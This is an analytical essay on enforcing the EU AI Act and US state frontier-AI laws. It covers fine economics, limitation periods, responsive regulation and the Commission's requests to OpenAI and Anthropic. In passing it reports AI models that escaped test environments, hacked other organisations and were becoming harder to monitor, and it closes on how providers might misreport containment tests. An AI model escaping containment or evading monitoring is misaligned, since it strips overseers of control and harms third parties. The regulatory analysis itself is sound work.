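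The campaign for a pause failed to delay the duties for general-purpose models, where a delay would have mattered most to the largest developers. If the Commission had agreed in July 2025 to a two-year pause, those duties would have begun in August 2027. Instead, as Mätzler notes, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The Commission could also ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. Under the pause, it would have had no binding duties on which to base those questions.

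The effect of American pressure is much harder to establish. Critics in Europe complained in the autumn of 2026 that enforcement was slow. Fear of tariffs could explain that, but so could a shortage of staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the office would move slowly even if nobody had threatened it. If it gets the staff it needs and still avoids hard cases against American companies, fear will look like a much stronger explanation.

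Withholding models has had no demonstrable effect on enforcement of the AI Act. The delays that GovAI studied were mostly about data protection, and they had largely stopped before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on models. The threat of losing models may, however, have made legislators more receptive to the Omnibus.

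## Fines: when breaking the rule costs less than following it

A company that can't change a rule or escape it can still break it and risk a fine. Whether this pays depends on the gain from the breach, the chance of punishment, the size of the fine and how long the fine takes to arrive.

### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Let *p* be the chance of conviction, *F* the punishment in money and *G* the gain from the offence. The offender's expected benefit is then

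*p* × U(*G* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*G*)

where U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this comes to *G* − *pF*. If obeying the rule would bring no gain, the breach pays when

*G* > *pF*

A fine also costs a company less the later it is due, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. If the company can earn 10% a year, a fine of €100 million due in five years costs it about €62 million in today's money.

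Suppose a provider has annual turnover of €10 billion and would gain €50 million by withholding information that the AI Act requires it to disclose. The Commission can fine it at most 3% of its turnover, which is €300 million.

| When the fine arrives | Value today of a €300 million fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| At once | €300 million | 17% |
| After 2 years | €248 million | 20% |
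| After 5 years | €186 million | 27% |
| After 10 years | €116 million | 43% |

Even a 17% chance of a fine is harder to reach than it looks, because several things have to go right for the regulator. Suppose the AI Office has a 60% chance of noticing the omission, a 70% chance of proving the breach, a 50% chance of choosing a fine over a gentler measure and an 80% chance of defending the fine in court. Each chance is at least 50%, but together they multiply to about 17%, which is barely enough if the fine is immediate and too little if it is delayed.

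Some of those odds may be too high. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only if these fail. Violations may also be difficult to prove. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covered reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

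The example also assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed €60 million after five years, the fine would be worth about €37 million today, and a company would profit from withholding the information even if it were certain to be fined.

The provider could also gain much more than €50 million by withholding its list of scraped websites, because copyright cases can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If publishing the list would add €400 million to the example provider's expected losses in court, even an immediate and certain fine of €300 million would not make it publish.

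Delaying a decision may make the maximum fine a stronger deterrent for a fast-growing AI company, although the Commission would have to be willing to impose it. The cap depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition law means the year before the decision. If the same reading applies here and the provider's turnover grows by 30% a year, its maximum fine after five years will be about €1.1 billion. That is worth about €690 million today, and a 7% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the provider.

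### What the Commission can fine, and for how long

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only to providers with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could be fined up to 75% of a year's revenue, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined at most 3%, which Lawfare points out is still more than €9 billion. The caps are higher in the Digital Services Act (6%) and the EU's data protection law (4%).

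The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful provider that makes an honest mistake should escape. The conduct must also be one of the following:

- breaking the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
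- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93, such as reducing a risk
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The same cap covers all four. Lawfare wrongly gives a lower cap, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing requests and denying access. A lower cap would reward obstruction, because the provider in the example could be fined €300 million for the breach but only €100 million for refusing to hand over the documents that proved it.

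Equal caps reduce this temptation but don't remove it. Article 101 doesn't specify whether a provider that breaks a rule and then hides the evidence can be fined up to the cap twice. If it can't, a provider that already expects the maximum fine risks little more by obstructing the investigation. The article also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in EU law are usually daily sums for continued disobedience, but it sets no rate for them.

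When the European Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the amount is proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the EU code or during the Commission's inquiries. Before deciding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Commission's procedural rules give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

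The provider can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and so can cancel, reduce or raise it. An appeal therefore risks a larger fine, but it may also delay payment. If the Court suspended payment of a €300 million fine for two years and charged no interest, the delay alone would be worth about €52 million to the provider, slightly more than it gained from the breach.

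The Commission's power to impose a fine expires after five years. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's reason for having such limits, which is proportionality. But the time limit is less helpful to companies than it sounds:

- If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it stops.
- A request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings starts the five years again.
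- The Commission must impose the fine within ten years at the latest, but any time that its decision spends before the Court doesn't count.
- Once a decision is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce payment, which its own attempts to collect the money can restart.

Suppose a provider publishes a summary without the required list of websites in September 2026 and corrects it in September 2029. If the omission counts as continuing conduct, the Commission has until September 2034 to fine the provider. A request for information in 2033 would extend the deadline to 2038, and the final limit would be September 2039. A company can therefore reasonably hope to delay a fine by waiting, though it can't expect to avoid one.

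The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to say how long a fine will take. The Digital Services Act offers some guidance. As Lawfare notes, the Commission opened cases against several platforms soon after the Act's duties began, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for transparency failures.

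### The caps in state law

Fines under the state laws don't depend on a company's size. The table includes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Law or bill | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million |
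| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of computing power | 30% of the cost of computing power |

The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), and the Illinois figures come from the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law has the same caps. In all three states, the penalty within the cap depends on the violation's severity.

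Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger penalties. California's lowered SB 53's cap from $10 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. New York's amendment cut the caps from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 1047 would have based penalties on a percentage of the cost of a model's computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that spent $500 million on computing power could have faced a $50 million penalty for a first violation, 50 times the present cap.

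If a breach is worth $50 million to a developer and counts as one violation, the fine under SB 53 cannot deter it, however likely punishment is. A developer certain to pay the full $1 million would still be $49 million ahead. Fines for first violations in all three states would total only $3 million.

The caps work better for duties that cost little to meet. Writing a framework or reporting an incident may cost a large developer less than $1 million, so a fairly likely penalty could be reason enough to do it. The caps are weakest where compliance means delaying a product, which is also where breaches are most likely to endanger people. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to repeat a safety test before release, the test takes three weeks, and the new model would earn $10 million a week. Skipping the test would be worth $30 million to the developer.

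### How many violations

Fines can match the gain from breaking a rule if one breach counts as many violations. For a developer with $50 million to gain, that would take at least 50 violations at the maximum penalty if punishment were certain. If the chance of punishment were one in six, it would take 300 for the expected fines to match the gain.

The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA contains no rule for counting violations. If a developer released a model without the required summaries of its risk assessments, the Attorney General could count one violation for the missing report, one for each missing summary, or one for each day without them. Counting by the day would bring the maximum fine above $50 million in under two months.

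The narrow reading seems more natural. SB 53 penalises a developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", which suggests one violation for each document. The examples in the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* are also whole failures, such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident. In Illinois, a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement owes up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The main penalty clause in the Illinois law has no daily rate, which implies that legislators did not intend one there.

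On the narrow reading, a developer that released five models in a year without the required reports could face $5 million in California and $13 million each in New York and Illinois, a total of $31 million. The New York and Illinois figures assume that each missing report after the first counts as a later violation, which carries a higher cap. A developer might argue that the higher cap applies only after a court has penalised it once, and the texts of both laws leave this question open.

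Older laws may expose developers to larger penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. Misleading 20,000 people could then cost a company $50 million. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) discusses the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies partly on this law. If the court counts one violation per user, companies may worry more about their public statements than about SB 53.

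### Size or certainty

In the simple condition, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest policy towards offenders who are indifferent to risk is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because investigators and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another.

Caps rule this policy out. The example provider gains €50 million from the breach and can't be fined more than €300 million, so the regulator has to do enough policing to keep the chance of punishment above 17%. If the chance were 10%, deterring the same breach would take a fine of more than €500 million. Even without a cap, a court might find that fine disproportionate to the gain, since Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Caps also protect companies from ruinous fines over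 duties that are still unclear.

Research on crime gives another reason to prefer certainty to severity. Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment. Two early studies of seven serious crimes in US states, including robbery and car theft, usually found the same. In Becker's model, this pattern implies that offenders like taking risks. In 2013, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of later research and also concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

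Those studies mostly concern individuals and ordinary crime, so they are weak evidence about AI companies. A company with many shareholders may well be close to indifferent to risk, so it would respond equally to either change. A start-up that a single fine could bankrupt has more reason to fear a large one. The EU's fixed sum of €15 million may therefore worry small providers more than the condition suggests.

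### Costs that the fine leaves out

Large companies still obey many rules when the fine would be less than the cost of complying, partly because a fine is only one of the costs of being caught. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model. The company in the earlier example that earns €600 million a year from EU customers would lose €50 million if its model were off the market for a month.

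Bad publicity can also cost developers money, and Steptoe warns them about losing the public's goodwill. Publicity usually comes with the investigation, years before any fine, so delay reduces its effect much less than it reduces a fine's. But when the fine is small, the loss from publicity has to be large to make up for it. For the breach worth $50 million, with a 50% chance of exposure and a $1 million fine, exposure would also have to cost the developer more than $99 million in lost business to make the breach unprofitable.

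How strongly customers would react depends on the breach. A bank might drop a supplier that hid a theft of its model weights, but it has much less reason to care about a missing list of websites used for training. Concern for reputation therefore probably gives companies more reason to follow the security rules than the rules on training data.

Some managers also comply because they think they should. Becker's model allows for this by including a person's willingness to break the law among the influences on offending, but it doesn't predict which companies' managers will feel this duty. IBM, for example, faced no fine for refusing researchers and was still unusually open about its training data, though it may have had commercial reasons.

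### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can weaken that sense of duty. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini attributed this to parents treating the fine as the price of extra childcare, which they could buy without guilt.

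AI companies are very different from parents, and a lawsuit by a state carries more stigma than a small charge at a nursery. But a company can easily budget for a penalty of at most $1 million. Managers who thought of a safety framework as a promise might start to see it as optional, with a known cost for breaking it, especially if a rival had paid the penalty and carried on.

A provider that pays a fine under the AI Act still has to comply, and the Commission can fine it again if it ignores a measure the Commission then requests. SB 53, by contrast, lets the Attorney General seek a penalty but gives no express power to make a developer publish the missing document or run the skipped test. The state would probably have to seek that kind of order under an older law, as it has in its case against OpenAI.

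## Matching enforcement to the company's conduct

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and then respond according to the company's conduct. Starting with persuasion avoids punishing companies that would have fixed the problem if asked, but persuasion alone will achieve little with a company that has worked out that a breach is profitable.

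### A ladder of measures

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's measures as a pyramid, which narrows toward the top because most cases should end near the base. From bottom to top, the measures are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom with every company, even one it distrusts. It moves up if the company defies it and comes back down once the company has repaired the breach.

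The severe measures matter mainly because companies know the regulator could use them. Ayres and Braithwaite called a regulator that has great powers but seldom uses them a "benign big gun", and argued that such a regulator can rely on persuasion. It also needs intermediate measures. An inspector whose only penalty is closing the factory won't impose it over a missing form, and the manager knows that.

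A regulator can therefore start enforcing a rule before it understands a company's motives. If it asked the three invented companies with half-page reports for a proper summary, the one that lacks skill would probably ask what a good one looks like. The one that thinks the rule unlawful would send a legal argument. The calculating one might promise a summary and then send very little, which would give the regulator a reason to escalate.

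### Why a company might cooperate

The political scientist John Scholz, who had worked with Kagan on why companies break rules, set out the logic in 1984 as a repeated game. In each round the company either complies in good faith or evades the rule. The regulator either cooperates, for example by overlooking trivial faults and allowing time for repairs, or enforces every rule to the letter. The invented numbers below show what the company gains in one round.

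| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | 0 |
| Company evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the company does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. The regulator is similarly tempted to penalize a company that has been open about its faults, because such a company is an easy target. If both act on these incentives, the company's payoff is 1 instead of the 3 it could have had, and the regulator has to force the company to hand over each document.

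Repetition can change the company's choice. Suppose the regulator begins by cooperating but turns strict for good after one evasion. Let *w* be the weight the company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Complying in every round is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

and evading now, followed by lasting hostility, is worth

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Complying is worth at least as much as evading when the weight *w* is 0.5 or more. For example, when *w* is 0.8, complying is worth 15 and evading is worth 9. When *w* is 0.3, complying is worth about 4.3 and evading about 5.4.

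The general condition shows what a regulator can influence:

*w* ≥ (gain from evasion − gain from cooperation) / (gain from evasion − gain under hostility)

If evasion were worth 9 instead of 5, the company would cooperate only if it valued the next round at least three quarters as much as the present one. Valuable secrets and profitable release dates therefore make cooperation harder to sustain, while a harsher response to evasion makes it easier.

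If a round lasts a year, a weight of one half means valuing next year's profit at half of this year's. Few established companies value it less than that, but a start-up that may run out of money could, and so could a developer that expects its next model to decide the race with its rivals.

Ayres and Braithwaite want the regulator to forgive a company that repairs the breach, rather than remain hostile permanently. Forgiveness also protects a company that the regulator has wrongly accused, but it makes evasion more attractive. If strict treatment lasts only two rounds, complying is the better choice only if the company values the next round at least 0.62 times as much as the present one. If it lasts one round, the company must value the next round as much as the present one. The regulator can reduce this problem by making the company repair the breach while strict treatment continues. The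 company's payoff in that round is then 0, and complying is the better choice if it values the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one.

All these results assume that the regulator sees every evasion before the next round begins. If it notices only some evasions, and the company can keep evading until one is noticed, the required weight becomes 1 / (1 + the chance of noticing).

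| Chance of noticing an evasion in each round | Weight the company must give the next round |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

The game describes the duty to publish a training-data summary fairly well, because anyone can see when a provider hasn't published one. But if a provider skips an internal safety test, there may be no evidence of it outside the company, and the regulator's patience then has little effect on whether the provider complies.

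### The steps in the AI Act

The AI Act gives the Commission graduated powers of this kind over general-purpose models. Lawfare describes the powers in Articles 91, 92 and 93 as designed to escalate in sequence.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | None needed | Ask questions and hold meetings | The company ignores the questions or answers poorly |
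| Request for information | Article 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | The answers are missing, misleading or too thin to judge compliance |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, through outside experts if it wishes | The tests reveal a breach or a serious risk |
| Structured dialogue | Articles 92 and 93 | Discuss tests, safeguards and possible remedies | The company offers nothing adequate |
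| Binding commitments | Article 93 | Make the company's own promises legally binding | The company breaks them |
| Required measures | Article 93 | Make the company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The company refuses |
| Fine | Article 101 | Fine the company | |

The steps need not follow the order of the rows exactly. For instance, a structured dialogue can take place before the Commission asks for access to a model or after an evaluation.

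When enforcement began in August 2026, some requests that providers had been free to decline became legally binding. In June, Agence Europe quoted the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that information requests and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

Even a formal request can start mildly. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for failing to respond. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but must not give a misleading answer. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a provider that treated the AI Office's letter as optional would be taking a risk.

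The European Commission can conduct an evaluation under Article 92 if the provider's answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues an alert about a systemic risk. The procedural rules of July 2026 require the Commission to specify what access it wants, on what conditions and by when. The provider can object that an outside expert lacks independence, but it cannot veto the appointment.

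Binding commitments under Article 93 resemble a settlement in EU competition law. If a provider offers a credible way to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. The provider avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets an enforceable commitment without years of litigation. Under the Act, the Commission "requests" the measures on the next step, but it can fine a provider that refuses, so these requests work much like orders.

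The procedural rules also govern cases that may end in a fine. The Commission begins such a case by opening proceedings, which does not mean it has found a breach. It can send requests, run evaluations and require measures without opening proceedings. The provider can reply to any preliminary findings, but the Commission may ignore information that arrives late. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

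In an emergency, the Commission can skip most of the usual enforcement steps. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

The rules also let the Commission scale back enforcement. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if the provider breaks its commitments, if the required measures don't work, if the provider supplied incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. This makes leniency safer, because the Commission can accept commitments without permanently giving up the case.

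California has fewer steps. Its Attorney General can talk to a developer, investigate it and sue, but SB 53 doesn't provide for anything like a model evaluation, a binding commitment or a recall.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Euractiv confirmed two days later that the Commission had acted that week. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported this on 1 September, and October reports concern further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

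The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it asked how they protected their computers and buildings to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen added in October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

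The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It chose developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. This closely follows the approach of Ayres and Braithwaite, because the Commission asked informally first and then sent a formal demand to the companies that ignored it.

The choice of companies for the security questions is harder to assess. Virkkunen said the request did not go to all providers because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. Leaving those companies out makes sense if they had already handed over the information. But a company can talk to the regulator often and still protect its model weights badly. It could also hold frequent meetings to avoid a formal demand backed by a penalty.

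Outsiders can't tell whether that happened, because Virkkunen did not say which companies the Commission had asked. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

Lawfare had discussed another option in May, which was to ask every signatory of the EU code how it was keeping its commitments. A routine request carries no stigma, and no company can persuade the regulator to exempt it. But a small office would have had to read a large number of answers, so the Commission had a practical reason to be selective.

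Mätzler found supervision before August "very cooperative" and thinks the requests mark a change. The requests were based on the assumption that providers had used the grace period to work out whether the rules covered their models, prepare the documentation, appoint a representative in the EU, and either sign the code or find another way to comply. Providers that had done this had already completed much of the work. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

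The copyright questions may have had some effect, since the AI Accountability Lab's count of training-data summaries roughly doubled between August and early December. Some of the new summaries would have appeared anyway as companies released new models, and nobody outside the Commission knows which developers had received a request. The quality of the summaries is less encouraging. OpenAI's September summary, for example, has no list of domains. A formal question may be enough to get a company to publish a thin summary where it had published none, but getting a better one probably requires another step.

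### OpenAI and Anthropic move up the ladder

The Commission has gone furthest with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, citing Euronews. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's page about the panel.

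The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Both companies replied. According to anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them by early December and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or any finding that either company broke the law.

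The case may depend on whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. Scannell said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had never envisaged models escaping from tests.

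A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not police testing itself, but argued that once a model escapes and affects the EU market, "the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face, one of the victims, has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording of Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a Commission press release from the summer, also lists AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address. The companies could reply that the Article 55 duties for a model begin only when its provider places it on the market. Until a court decides, a company has a defensible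 reason to resist each further step, and the Commission can't easily treat that resistance as bad faith.

Other developers will also notice how the Commission treats companies that come forward. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and offered documents, and they may be the first to face formal proceedings under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those proceedings may be justified, since disclosing a serious failure does not repair it. But members of the scientific panel worried that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. If the Commission treats a company that discloses an incident no better than one that hides it, developers will learn not to disclose. The Commission could give clear credit for early disclosure when it decides on remedies, even if it opens a case.

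### Long dialogue and capture

Critics of responsive enforcement worry about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that this was a real danger. Cooperation grows best when the same people meet repeatedly and officials have wide discretion, but a company needs the same conditions to win officials over.

The AI Office is exposed to this danger because it depends on the companies for much of its technical knowledge and regularly meets signatories of the EU code in the Signatory Taskforce. Long dialogue is also a bigger problem in this industry than in most. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the August requests and early December, so an office still discussing an older model's safeguards would already have been behind.

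Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in public interest groups as a third party, with all the information that the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take a company to court. With that information, a group would notice if officials had become too friendly with the company, and it could act if the officials would not.

The EU gives outside parties only a limited role. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint from a company that builds on a model, it must let that company comment before closing them. The procedural rules don't give rights holders or safety groups the same right. Giving these groups full access would conflict with the Act's confidentiality rules, and some of the material could help a thief.

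Outside groups can still press for action in public. Uuk describes an open letter in which the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use all their enforcement powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories had no access to the companies' replies, so they could not say which replies warranted more enforcement.

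Defenders can also point to the time limits for fines. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, so a provider can't avoid a fine simply by talking until the period ends. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that a further draft would restart the period at any of six investigative steps. However, these rules don't speed up the dialogue, and a provider may have retired the model by the time the Commission gives up on talks.

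A deadline and a published result for each dialogue would be a more useful protection. Lawfare argues that binding commitments could become a powerful tool if the AI Office uses them early and transparently. If the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, Lawfare expects providers to conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation, and calculating companies would be the first to do so.

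### When a measure sends the wrong message

Responsive enforcement relies on each side interpreting the other's behavior correctly. A regulator that mistakes confusion for defiance will escalate when it should explain the rule. A small developer might fail to answer an informal question because nobody there knew who should reply. If the regulator mentions fines in its next letter, the developer may hand everything to outside lawyers, who will advise it to say as little as possible.

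Companies can also misread the regulator. A 2009 study of the Dutch food safety authority by Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk found that inspectors differed in how they would respond to similar cases, and that businesses tended to find the inspectors' approach more coercive than the inspectors intended. The AI Office deals with far fewer companies and can coordinate its staff more easily. But many of its letters go to legal departments in other countries, which may read a "simple request" from Brussels as the start of a prosecution.

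Defenders reply that the ladder corrects such mistakes better than a fixed policy would. A company that the Commission has misjudged can explain itself, supply the missing document and return to the bottom. This works if escalation begins with small steps and the Commission explains in each letter why it is writing and what would end the matter. It works less well for a company with a sincere legal objection, which will look defiant at every step. In that case, the question should go to a court quickly.

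The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised a more serious problem in 2008. They argued that where a failure could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to a severe measure, because learning about the company step by step would be too risky. The regulator has time to send several letters about a late training-data summary, but it may not have that time if a model helps people make biological weapons. The power to order interim measures largely meets this objection in law, since it lets the Commission act first and talk to the company afterwards. In practice, the Commission must still find out about the danger in time and be willing to keep a product off the market on incomplete evidence.

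### A last step that nobody expects

The ladder is less effective if companies doubt that the regulator will ever use its most severe sanctions. In Scholz's game, this doubt raises the payoff a company expects under hostility. If it expects 2.5 a round instead of 1, complying is worthwhile only if it values the next round at least 0.8 times as much as the current one, up from 0.5. If it expects 3, hostility leaves it no worse off, so it has no reason to comply.

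Companies have reason to doubt that the EU will enforce the AI Act strictly. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt every European business that had built a product on it, and the US government has threatened tariffs over fines on American technology companies. The German MEP Axel Voss has complained that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. Uuk also summarises a New York Times article that found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

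Ayres and Braithwaite respond that a regulator with many measures does not have to bluff about using the largest one. The Commission can restrict one use of a model, make the provider repeat a test, or impose a fine well below the cap. Blocking a new model is much less disruptive than withdrawing an old one, because nobody depends on the new one yet. The Commission's threats are therefore most credible just before or soon after a release, which is also when a provider has most to lose from delay.

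The early cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA) offer some support for this defence. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. The Commission said it might suspend the rewards programme, and TikTok paused it within days. By August TikTok had committed to keep the programme out of the EU, and the Commission had made that commitment binding. The programme was new, so TikTok gave up little by withdrawing it, and the Commission could have carried out its threat without upsetting many users.

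Two decisions in December 2025 show the Commission using the ladder to treat companies differently based on their conduct. It had found fault with the public advertising archives that X and TikTok must both keep. TikTok offered changes, which the Commission made binding without a fine. On the same day, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its advertising archive. The fine on X also covered misleading verification badges and researchers' access to data, so the cases were not identical. Still, other platforms could see that offering a remedy had led to a better result than contesting the charge.

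X's case also shows how slow the upper steps can be. The Commission opened it in December 2023, about four months after the DSA's main duties began to apply to the largest platforms, and published its first preliminary findings in July 2024. It fined X 17 months later. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have started about as quickly as it did against X. If the case then takes about as long, a fine would come in late 2028 or early 2029.

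Lawfare argues that the DSA's early cases led platforms to take their duties more seriously even before any fine, though it offers no measurements. The AI Office may find that effect harder to repeat, because the DSA team was larger and had years of experience from competition cases. The DSA team could also check some remedies by opening an app, but the AI Office can't see from outside whether a developer has kept a promise to contain its models during tests.

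## How regulators check what companies tell them

The AI Office learns about a developer's safety tests mainly from the developer, which chooses what to test for, decides what counts as passing, runs the tests and writes the report. The AI Office has ways to check the developer's account, but the right one depends on what is wrong with that account.

### False information, selective information and ignorance

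Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that its model stayed inside a closed test environment in all 200 trials. The statement could mislead the Office in three ways:

- False information: the model got out in six of the trials, and the provider knows it.
- Selective information: the model stayed inside in those 200 trials, but it got out in others that the provider doesn't mention.
- Ignorance: the provider believes what it wrote, but its monitoring could not have detected an escape.

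Selective reporting can mislead badly even when every reported number is correct. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one safety test, and the company runs five independent tests. The model then has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of passing at least one. If the company reports only a test the model passed, an auditor who checks the report against that test's records will find no mistake.

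| What is wrong | What can expose it | What will probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives false information | Original test records; a whistleblower; an audit | A second report by the same company |
| The company selects what to report | A full list of the tests it ran; staff who know about the others; a form with a box for each answer | A check that the reported figures match the records |
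| The company doesn't know | Tests by outsiders; victims and independent researchers | Whistleblowers; requests for documents |

The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. It is harder to punish a company for failing to hand over information it doesn't have. A company with poor monitoring may look safer than a careful one because it has fewer incidents to report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

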